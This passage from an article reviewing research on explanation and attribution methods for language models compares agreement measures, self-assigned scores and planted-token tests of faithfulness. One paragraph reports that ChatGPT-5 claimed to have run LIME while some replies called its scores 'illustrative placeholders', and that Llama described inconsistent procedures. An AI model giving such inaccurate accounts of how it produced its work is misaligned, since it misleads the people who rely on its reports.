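The choice of k mattered more. For k = 1, 2 and 3, Trinh and colleagues measured how much of the full context's benefit the original model kept when given only the top k passages, and how much it lost without them. They then took the geometric mean of the two measures.

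| Model | Best method at k = 1 | Best at k = 2 | Best at k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | TracLLM (.61) | AttriBoT (.50) | ContextCite (.56) |
| Qwen3 8B | TracLLM (.62) | TracLLM (.70) | TracLLM (.65) |
| Qwen3 32B | TracLLM (.46) | TracLLM (.55) | TracLLM (.66) |

On Llama, testing only one value of k could have made any of three methods look best, depending on the value chosen. But these changes in the best method may be mostly noise. The shares that Trinh and colleagues report for these methods are all multiples of one eighth, after rounding. This suggests that Llama answered only about eight more questions with the full context than without context, so one or two questions could determine which method scores best.

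Trinh and colleagues want the ranking to stay the same after training, because a passage that supports the answer still supports it. But a model that has learned a fact may no longer need the passage that states it. If a method is meant to measure the effect of removing that passage, the passage's score should fall, and a low overlap between the rankings before and after training is then correct.

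### Attributions for an answer and for its explanation

Context attribution leaves out the free-text explanation a model generates for its answer. One way to include that explanation in a comparison is to compute attributions for it too, scoring each input token once for its contribution to the answer and once for its contribution to the explanation. Both sets of scores cover the whole input, so researchers can correlate them even if the explanation mentions only two words from the input.

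An earlier version of this test, CC-SHAP, uses SHAP and takes more than four minutes per example. Its original evaluation covered only about 100 examples per test. Researchers still use it. For instance, *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) uses it in studying how compressing a model affects its explanations. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) uses LIME and a version of Integrated Gradients instead, which take much less computation. Admoni, Amir and colleagues collected over 85,000 decisions by two Llama models on multiple-choice questions, with about five explanations for each.

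They compared the scores by Spearman's correlation and by cosine similarity, which is Pearson correlation without subtracting the means. In the film review, the cosine similarity of A and B is 0.98. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on ECQA, a set of common-sense questions. "Worst" and "best" are the lowest and highest scores among the five explanations of each answer, averaged over all answers.

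| Attribution method and measure | Worst | Mean | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, cosine | .08 | .08 | .09 |
| LIME, Spearman | .05 | .18 | .32 |
| Integrated Gradients, cosine | .01 | .02 | .02 |
| Integrated Gradients, Spearman | .34 | .42 | .49 |

Cosine similarity barely differs between the best and worst explanations, while Spearman's correlation differs a lot. Admoni and colleagues conclude that Spearman's correlation separates good explanations from bad ones more effectively. They also report that Spearman's correlation is consistently higher than cosine similarity, but for Llama 3.1 with LIME its mean is lower on two sets of science questions (0.12 against 0.14 and 0.11 against 0.16).

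The wider gap between the best and worst explanations is not good evidence for full-ranking correlation, because the best explanation is defined as the one with the highest score on the measure itself. The gap shows only that Spearman correlation varies more between explanations, and noise would have the same effect. If the five explanations ranked 77 tokens in random orders, the average gap between the highest and lowest Spearman correlations would be 0.27, the same as in the LIME results. A multiple-choice question with its options and instructions is probably not much shorter than 77 tokens.

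Integrated Gradients gives the same scores every time, so random sampling can't explain its gap of 0.15. The five explanations must depend on the input in different ways, though they may differ only on its minor words.

A better check is whether two attribution methods rate the same explanations as good. Admoni and colleagues used LIME and Integrated Gradients to rank the same five explanations for each of 10,880 questions. The top-ranked explanation matched about 20% of the time, and the top three overlapped by about 60%. Admoni and colleagues call this moderate agreement, but random rankings of five explanations would agree just as much, so which explanation counts as good seems to depend entirely on the attribution method.

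Their training experiment is more favourable to Spearman correlation. They trained Llama 3.1 to prefer the explanation with the highest Spearman correlation over the one with the lowest. With LIME on ECQA, the mean correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.21. Mean cosine similarity, which was not used in training, also rose, from 0.08 to 0.10, so Spearman correlation probably captures something besides noise. But the improvement did not carry over to other attribution methods. After training on Integrated Gradients scores, the mean Spearman correlation measured with LIME was 0.177, the same as before.

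Admoni and colleagues did not train a comparison model on cosine similarity or test any top-k measure. Their evidence may favour Spearman correlation over cosine similarity, but it cannot show that comparing full rankings is better than comparing top tokens. The results for Integrated Gradients suggest that a top-k comparison would have given quite different results. The Spearman correlation was 0.42 and the cosine similarity 0.02, which probably means that the answer and the explanation rank the input's many minor tokens in a similar order but have their largest scores on different tokens. In the film review, by contrast, the methods had the same top four tokens and differed on the rest.

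### Scores that a model assigns itself

Another way to get a full ranking is to ask the model to score every part of the input. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) did this with ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B. Entity resolution means deciding whether two database records, such as two camera listings, describe the same thing. The models scored either whole attributes, such as the price, or individual tokens.

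Teofili and colleagues used a plain prompt, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one with ten worked examples. Kendall's tau between the attribute rankings from different prompts averaged about 0.6 for ChatGPT-5 and was often between 0 and 0.5 for the other two models. Most of the records had only three to eight attributes, so unimportant attributes can't be the main reason for the low values.

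The models also had to produce a counterfactual, an altered pair of records that would reverse the decision. If the scores and the counterfactual both reflect what mattered, the model should change the attributes it scored highest. Teofili and colleagues measured this with a version of top-k overlap:

top-k overlap = (changed features among the k highest-scored) / (all changed features).

They also used a measure without a cutoff, the share of the total score that belongs to the changed features. Each table cell gives the top-k overlap, followed by this share.

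| Model and unit | Plain prompt | Step by step | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5, attributes | .37 / .73 | .32 / .72 | .34 / .78 |
| Llama 3.1, attributes | .01 / .06 | .02 / .20 | .45 / .34 |
| Claude 4.6, attributes | .36 / .43 | .15 / .41 | .14 / .28 |
| ChatGPT-5, tokens | .01 / .25 | .02 / .23 | .02 / .21 |
| Llama 3.1, tokens | .03 / .24 | .02 / .18 | .05 / .05 |
| Claude 4.6, tokens | .01 / .07 | .01 / .13 | .00 / .03 |

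Teofili and colleagues may have mixed up ChatGPT-5 and Claude. In their discussion, Claude has the higher agreement and improves with examples, while ChatGPT-5 does best with the plain prompt. This matches the figures only if the two labels are swapped, so the results don't show which model is more consistent. Llama's attribute scores had almost no overlap with its counterfactuals unless the prompt included examples.

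The paper also gives no value of k for these results. Teofili and colleagues may have used the starting values from Ellmer, an explanation method they propose, which are half of the attributes or five tokens. If k was half of the attributes, random scores would give an overlap of about 0.5, more than any model achieved. Either k was smaller, or the models' scores and counterfactuals agreed less than random ones would.

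The two measures can also diverge because top-k overlap depends on how many attributes the counterfactual changes. If a model rewrites all six attributes of a record and k is 3, the overlap is 0.5 whatever the scores are, while the share of the total score is 1. This could be why the overlap is 0.37 but the share is 0.73 in the figures labelled ChatGPT-5.

Explanations were also inconsistent between tokens and whole attributes. Teofili and colleagues averaged the token scores within each attribute and compared the result with the scores the same model had given to whole attributes. Tau was often close to zero. Averaging may partly explain this, since it dilutes the score of a single decisive word in a long product description. But even CERTA, an attribution method that changes the records and observes the model's decisions, had an average tau of only 0.15 to 0.35, depending on the model.

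Teofili and colleagues found that removing the features scored highest by CERTA and a similar method reduced the models' accuracy much more than removing the features the models themselves scored highest. They also asked each model how it had produced its scores. Claude described a rule of thumb based on which attributes differed between the records, and said that it had not run a formal method. ChatGPT-5 usually claimed to have run LIME, although some of its replies called the scores "illustrative placeholders". Llama gave different procedures for different records, including word similarity, a variant of SHAP and setting every score to zero.

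## What agreement between explanations can show

Top-k overlap, Kendall's tau and Pearson correlation measure how similar two explanations are, but many researchers treat agreement with established methods as evidence that an explanation is faithful to the model. Neely and colleagues call this practice "agreement as evaluation". They cite several papers that present a higher correlation with existing methods as a sign that a new form of attention is more faithful. If agreement has little to do with faithfulness, a better measure of agreement won't make this inference valid.

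### Is there one correct ranking?

Neely and colleagues argue that using agreement to evaluate explanations assumes a single ideal ranking of the tokens, which every good method should find. They doubt that such a ranking exists. Token scores may capture only a small part of a model's behaviour, so several different rankings could be faithful. Two faithful methods might then correlate weakly, and both would look worse than they are. A top-k comparison makes a similar assumption, that there is one correct set of top tokens, though it doesn't require one correct order for all the tokens.

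Part of their argument concerns people more than models. They note that annotators can easily pick out a few strongly positive or negative words but may not know how to rank the rest, which is a problem for judging plausibility. They recommend instead that people check whether explanations match their intuition for a particular use. This also measures plausibility, although they suggest combining it with other diagnostic tests.

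Jukić and colleagues argue, by contrast, that a trained model can have only one importance ranking for a given decision because its parameters are fixed. On this view, if two methods disagree, at least one must be unfaithful. They accept that an easy example may have many plausible explanations, but not that it can have many faithful ones.

An invented model from Camburu and colleagues shows why a fixed model doesn't guarantee a single ranking. The model gives a film review a score of 0.9 if it contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0. The review "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good" therefore scores 0.9. The table gives the Shapley values from their example and adds the leave-one-out scores.

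| Word | Shapley value | Fall in score when the word is removed |
|---|---|---|
| good | .417 | .2 |
| nice | .367 | 0 |
| very | .116 | .2 |

The Shapley value ranks "nice" second because the model would fall back on it if "very" or "good" were missing. Leave-one-out gives it a score of zero because the model never reaches the rule about "nice" on this review. The two methods share only one of their top two words, so feature agreement at k = 2 is 0.5. Neither method is wrong, and we know all of the model's rules and therefore its output for every possible review. The methods disagree because the rules don't determine how to summarize that behaviour as one number per word.

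A weaker version of the claim by Jukić and colleagues still holds. Several rankings can be faithful, but not every ranking is. For example, the word "movie" has no effect on this model under either definition, so a method that ranked it first would be wrong.

### Matching the settings before comparing

In their 2026 survey of methods that divide a prediction among its inputs, Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements to choices that papers often leave unstated. One is the value function, which defines the model's output when only some tokens are present. Others are the baseline and the path along which a method averages gradients, as well as the distribution of altered inputs on which it tests the model. Methods that pass scores backward through the network also need a rule for dividing them at each layer.

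Changing only the value function can change a ranking, even when the Shapley values are exact. Suppose a classifier responds only to the word "Kong", and "Hong" and "Kong" always occur together in its data. If we fill in missing words from unrelated texts, "Kong" gets all the credit. If we fill them in with whatever normally accompanies the remaining words, we restore "Kong" whenever "Hong" is present, so each word gets half the credit.

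Sarpong and Commey conclude that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the two methods share a value function, baseline, path and distribution of altered inputs. Otherwise it reflects the choices. They propose a protocol for investigating disagreements:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output number and score the same units, such as words or pieces of words.
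2. Compare their value functions and baselines.
3. Estimate each method's approximation error by comparing it with a run that uses a larger computing budget.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the earlier checks reveal no mismatch.

The choice of which quantity to explain is easy to overlook. In Nguyen's experiment, explaining a token's probability instead of its log probability was enough to replace more than half of the top five tokens.

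The protocol is better at attributing disagreements to these choices or to approximation error than at finding informative ones. Sarpong and Commey themselves describe an attribution method as a function of these choices. If two methods match on all of them and the third step rules out approximation error, the methods should compute the same quantity, leaving little to report at the fourth step.

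Their principle is also too strong, because methods with different settings can disagree because of the model itself. For a linear model, Integrated Gradients, Shapley values and leave-one-out all give identical scores if they use the same baseline. So if exact versions of these methods disagree when they share a baseline, the model is not linear between that baseline and the input.

Neely and colleagues also found that, on SST-2, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT agreed closely for the BiLSTM but hardly at all for DistilBERT. They used the padding token as the baseline wherever a method needed one. Since the two methods differed in the same way for both models, the drop in agreement must come from the models or from how well DeepLIFT's rules suit a transformer.

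### Agreement as independent confirmation

In their 2024 paper, Kamp and colleagues defend agreement on more modest grounds, citing the scientific principle of reproducibility that a finding is more likely to be correct if different methods lead to it. When one method disagrees with the majority, either side or both may be unfaithful, but they consider the majority more likely to be right. They therefore speculate that gradient times input and Integrated Gradients were among the less faithful of their six methods, since each agreed with the others about as poorly as with a shuffled version of its own scores.

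This argument can work even if the methods are poor. Suppose two methods each find the most important token in a 20-token text only 30% of the time, and otherwise pick one of the other 19 at random. If they make their errors independently and pick the same token, the probability that it is the right one is

0.3² / (0.3² + 0.7²/19) = 0.78.

But if each method picks the final full stop in half of its errors, the two will often agree on it, and the probability that a shared choice is right drops to 0.41. If the second method copies the first, the probability is 0.30, the same as for the first method alone.

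Kamp and colleagues warn that some methods correlate by design and that it is hard to assemble a set that represents different ways of interpreting a model. Their own six methods are not independent. LIME and Partition SHAP, which agreed best, both work by altering the input and observing the output, and two of the others are versions of Integrated Gradients. A researcher who added three more versions of Integrated Gradients could turn an outlier into the majority.

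### Training models so that their explanations agree

Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, trained networks to be accurate and to have explanations that agree. Training adjusts a network to minimize a loss, which normally measures only its errors. They added the correlation between two explanations of the same example:

loss = (1 − λ) × classification loss − λ × [μ × Spearman correlation + (1 − μ) × Pearson correlation].

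Here λ sets the weight of agreement relative to accuracy, and μ divides that weight between the two correlations. The paper prints a plus sign before λ, but minimizing that version would make the explanations disagree.

They combined Pearson's and Spearman's correlations to compare explanations from the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, because each correlation can miss a similarity that the other detects. In one of their examples, Spearman's correlation is 1.00 and Pearson's is −0.83, since their version of Spearman's ranks scores by magnitude and ignores the sign. Ranks change in jumps, which gradient-based training can't use, so they replaced the ranks with a smooth approximation.

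The networks were small and classified tabular data with six or seven features, so the results may not carry over to language models. On housing data, with λ = 0.5, pairwise rank agreement on unseen examples rose from 87% to 96% between the two methods used in the loss, and from 56% to 79% between SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not used in the loss. If there were no ties, Kendall's tau rose from 0.74 to 0.92 for the first pair and from 0.12 to 0.58 for the second.

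Schwarzschild and colleagues report improvement on all six of Krishna and colleagues' agreement measures, four of which concern the top k. The datasets have so few features that large top-k sets have to overlap, which makes top-k agreement weaker evidence than the other two measures. Accuracy fell by at most 1.7 percentage points on any of the three datasets, and the networks still beat a linear model.

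It is much less clear that the explanations became more faithful. Schwarzschild and colleagues had no correct scores to compare against, so they doubled the number of features by adding random ones and counted how often an explanation placed at least one random feature in its top five. A random ranking would do so almost 99% of the time. Training for agreement lowered the rate in 12 of the 18 combinations of six methods and three datasets, and raised it in five. The rate fell from 43.1% to 0.1% for SmoothGrad on the bank marketing data, but rose from 8.7% to 20.4% for SHAP on the housing data.

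They conclude that their training did not corrupt the explanations, which is a reasonable reading of these numbers. But the test can't show that the order of the useful features became more accurate. The explanations before and after training also describe different networks. If the new network is simpler, its explanations may well be more faithful to it, but they don't explain the old one.

The new networks were closer to linear. That can't be the whole reason their explanations agreed more, because a standard penalty on large weights made networks similarly linear but barely changed agreement.

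Training for agreement also makes agreement less useful as evidence, because a high correlation between two methods is not independent confirmation when the loss includes that correlation. The penalties that Jukić and colleagues used act on the network's internal representations and never involve attribution scores, so the higher agreement was a side effect. Earlier work had found that the same penalties made attention more faithful. Together, these findings give some support to Jukić and colleagues' view that unfaithful attention and disagreement between methods have a common cause.

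### Planted words

A researcher who knows which tokens a model relies on can test faithfulness without using agreement. In the shortcut experiments of Bastings and colleagues, tokens planted in copies of real texts determine the label. The simplest of the three versions uses one token. In the "context" version, one token determines the label only if a second is also present. In the "pair" version, the order of two tokens determines the label.

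The two harder versions also included some ordinary texts with one of the two tokens inserted and the label unchanged, so a planted token alone did not show that a text was artificial. The added copies made each dataset 20% larger.

Their main measure, precision at k, is the share of the planted tokens that a method places in its top k. The table shows the average precision for some of the methods. Integrated Gradients uses a mask or unknown-word token as its baseline.

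| Model and method | SST-2: one token | Context | Pair | IMDB: one token | Context | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, plain gradient | .99 | .99 | 1.00 | .99 | .87 | .96 |
| BERT, gradient times input | .29 | .58 | .31 | .59 | .35 | .50 |
| BERT, Integrated Gradients | .71 | .58 | .71 | .99 | .62 | .61 |
| BERT, LIME | .98 | .88 | .77 | .99 | .77 | .71 |
| LSTM, plain gradient | .95 | .50 | .51 | 1.00 | .50 | .52 |
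| LSTM, gradient times input | 1.00 | .76 | .92 | 1.00 | .35 | .81 |
| LSTM, Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | .87 | .71 | 1.00 | .71 | .79 |
| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 | .84 | .85 | 1.00 | .66 | .80 |

An explanation method that reliably finds one planted token may not reliably find two. For the LSTM on IMDB, gradient times input always found a single planted token but found only 35% of the tokens in the context version.

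For BERT on SST-2, disagreement between explanation methods would have exposed a bad one. The plain gradient ranked the single planted token first in 99% of texts and LIME did so in 98%, so their top tokens must have matched in at least 97%. Gradient times input ranked the planted token first in only 29%, so its top token can have matched the plain gradient's in at most 30%. Jukić and colleagues would predict this, and it fits Kamp and colleagues' suspicion about gradient times input.

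Agreement would have been misleading in another case. For BERT, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros had exactly the same precision as gradient times input on every dataset and version of the shortcut. The two methods would probably have agreed almost perfectly while missing the single planted token in 71% of the SST-2 texts, so a majority vote that included both would have counted the same error twice.

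Which method is most reliable also depends on the model. The plain gradient was the best of these methods for BERT, but for the LSTM it found only about half of the tokens in the two-token versions. Good results on one model are therefore weak evidence that a method will be reliable on another.

The precision of Integrated Gradients depended heavily on the baseline. For BERT and a single-token shortcut in IMDB reviews, it was 0.99 with the mask token as baseline, 0.59 with zeros and 0.28 with the padding token. In Sarpong and Commey's terms, these versions compute different quantities, so we shouldn't expect them to agree. But only the mask-token version suits a developer who wants to find the shortcut.

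Because precision at k doesn't show how far down the missing tokens are, Bastings and colleagues also measured how many of the top-ranked tokens a reader must check to find all the planted ones. On comments labelled for toxicity, two ways of turning the LSTM's gradients into scores had similar precision for the planted pair, 0.56 and 0.60, but a reader had to check an average of 13 tokens with the first and 21 with the second.

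### Words that matter and words that don't

Planted tokens may be easier to detect than the evidence in ordinary text. Camburu and colleagues avoided planted tokens by using their two-step model of beer reviews, which predicts the rating only from words it has selected. An unselected word can still influence the rating, however. For example, the model might select only "very" from the phrase "very good" and use it as a signal that "good" followed.

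To exclude such cases, they ran the model again on the selected words and kept a review only if the model selected all of them a second time. They also required at least one clearly relevant word, whose removal changed the rating by 0.1 or more. The two filters left 12% to 23% of the reviews, depending on the aspect of the beer.

To pass the test, an explanation must rank every clearly relevant word above every unselected word, and its top word must be a selected one. Selected words with smaller effects can rank anywhere, because nobody knows how much they matter. The test therefore doesn't require a value of k or a complete correct ranking.

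Camburu and colleagues tested LIME, SHAP and L2X, which learns to pick the K words that carry the most information about the model's output. Each cell of the table gives the percentage of reviews in which the top word had no effect, followed by the percentage in which at least one word with no effect outranked a clearly relevant word.

| Aspect of the beer | LIME | SHAP | L2X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 4.2 / 24.4 | 4.7 / 16.8 | 6.6 / 28.9 |
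| Aroma | 14.8 / 32.1 | 4.2 / 13.5 | 13.0 / 31.6 |
| Palate | 2.9 / 13.9 | 2.7 / 9.2 | 12.8 / 29.8 |

L2X did worst on appearance and palate, although it was the only one of the three designed to find the words a model used on a single input. Camburu and colleagues suspect its main handicap is that K must be known in advance.

Some of the errors counted against SHAP may not be errors under the Shapley definition. In the invented film review, "nice" has no effect on the prediction, yet its exact Shapley value is three times that of "very", so a correct Shapley explanation would fail this test. Camburu and colleagues acknowledge that LIME and SHAP have a different goal, but included both because researchers compare such methods directly anyway.

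### The order of the other tokens

Jukić and colleagues object that planted tokens give a correct answer for only a few positions and don't show the relative importance of the rest. On long texts, this leaves most of the ranking untested. In a 200-token review with two planted tokens, a perfect precision score determines the order of only 396 of the 19,900 token pairs, or 2%. Two methods could both score perfectly and still have a tau of about 0.02 with each other.

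The beer review test leaves a similar gap because the order of the unselected words, about 123 in the average aroma review, does not affect the result. Camburu and colleagues present it as a necessary test that can catch definite errors, not as proof that a method is right in general.

Neely and colleagues planned to build artificial data in which each example has a single correct top-k set or a single correct full ranking. Knowing a model's rules is not enough to determine a correct full ranking. In the invented film-review model, for example, every rule is known, but whether "nice" belongs above or below "very" still depends on what the researcher means by importance.
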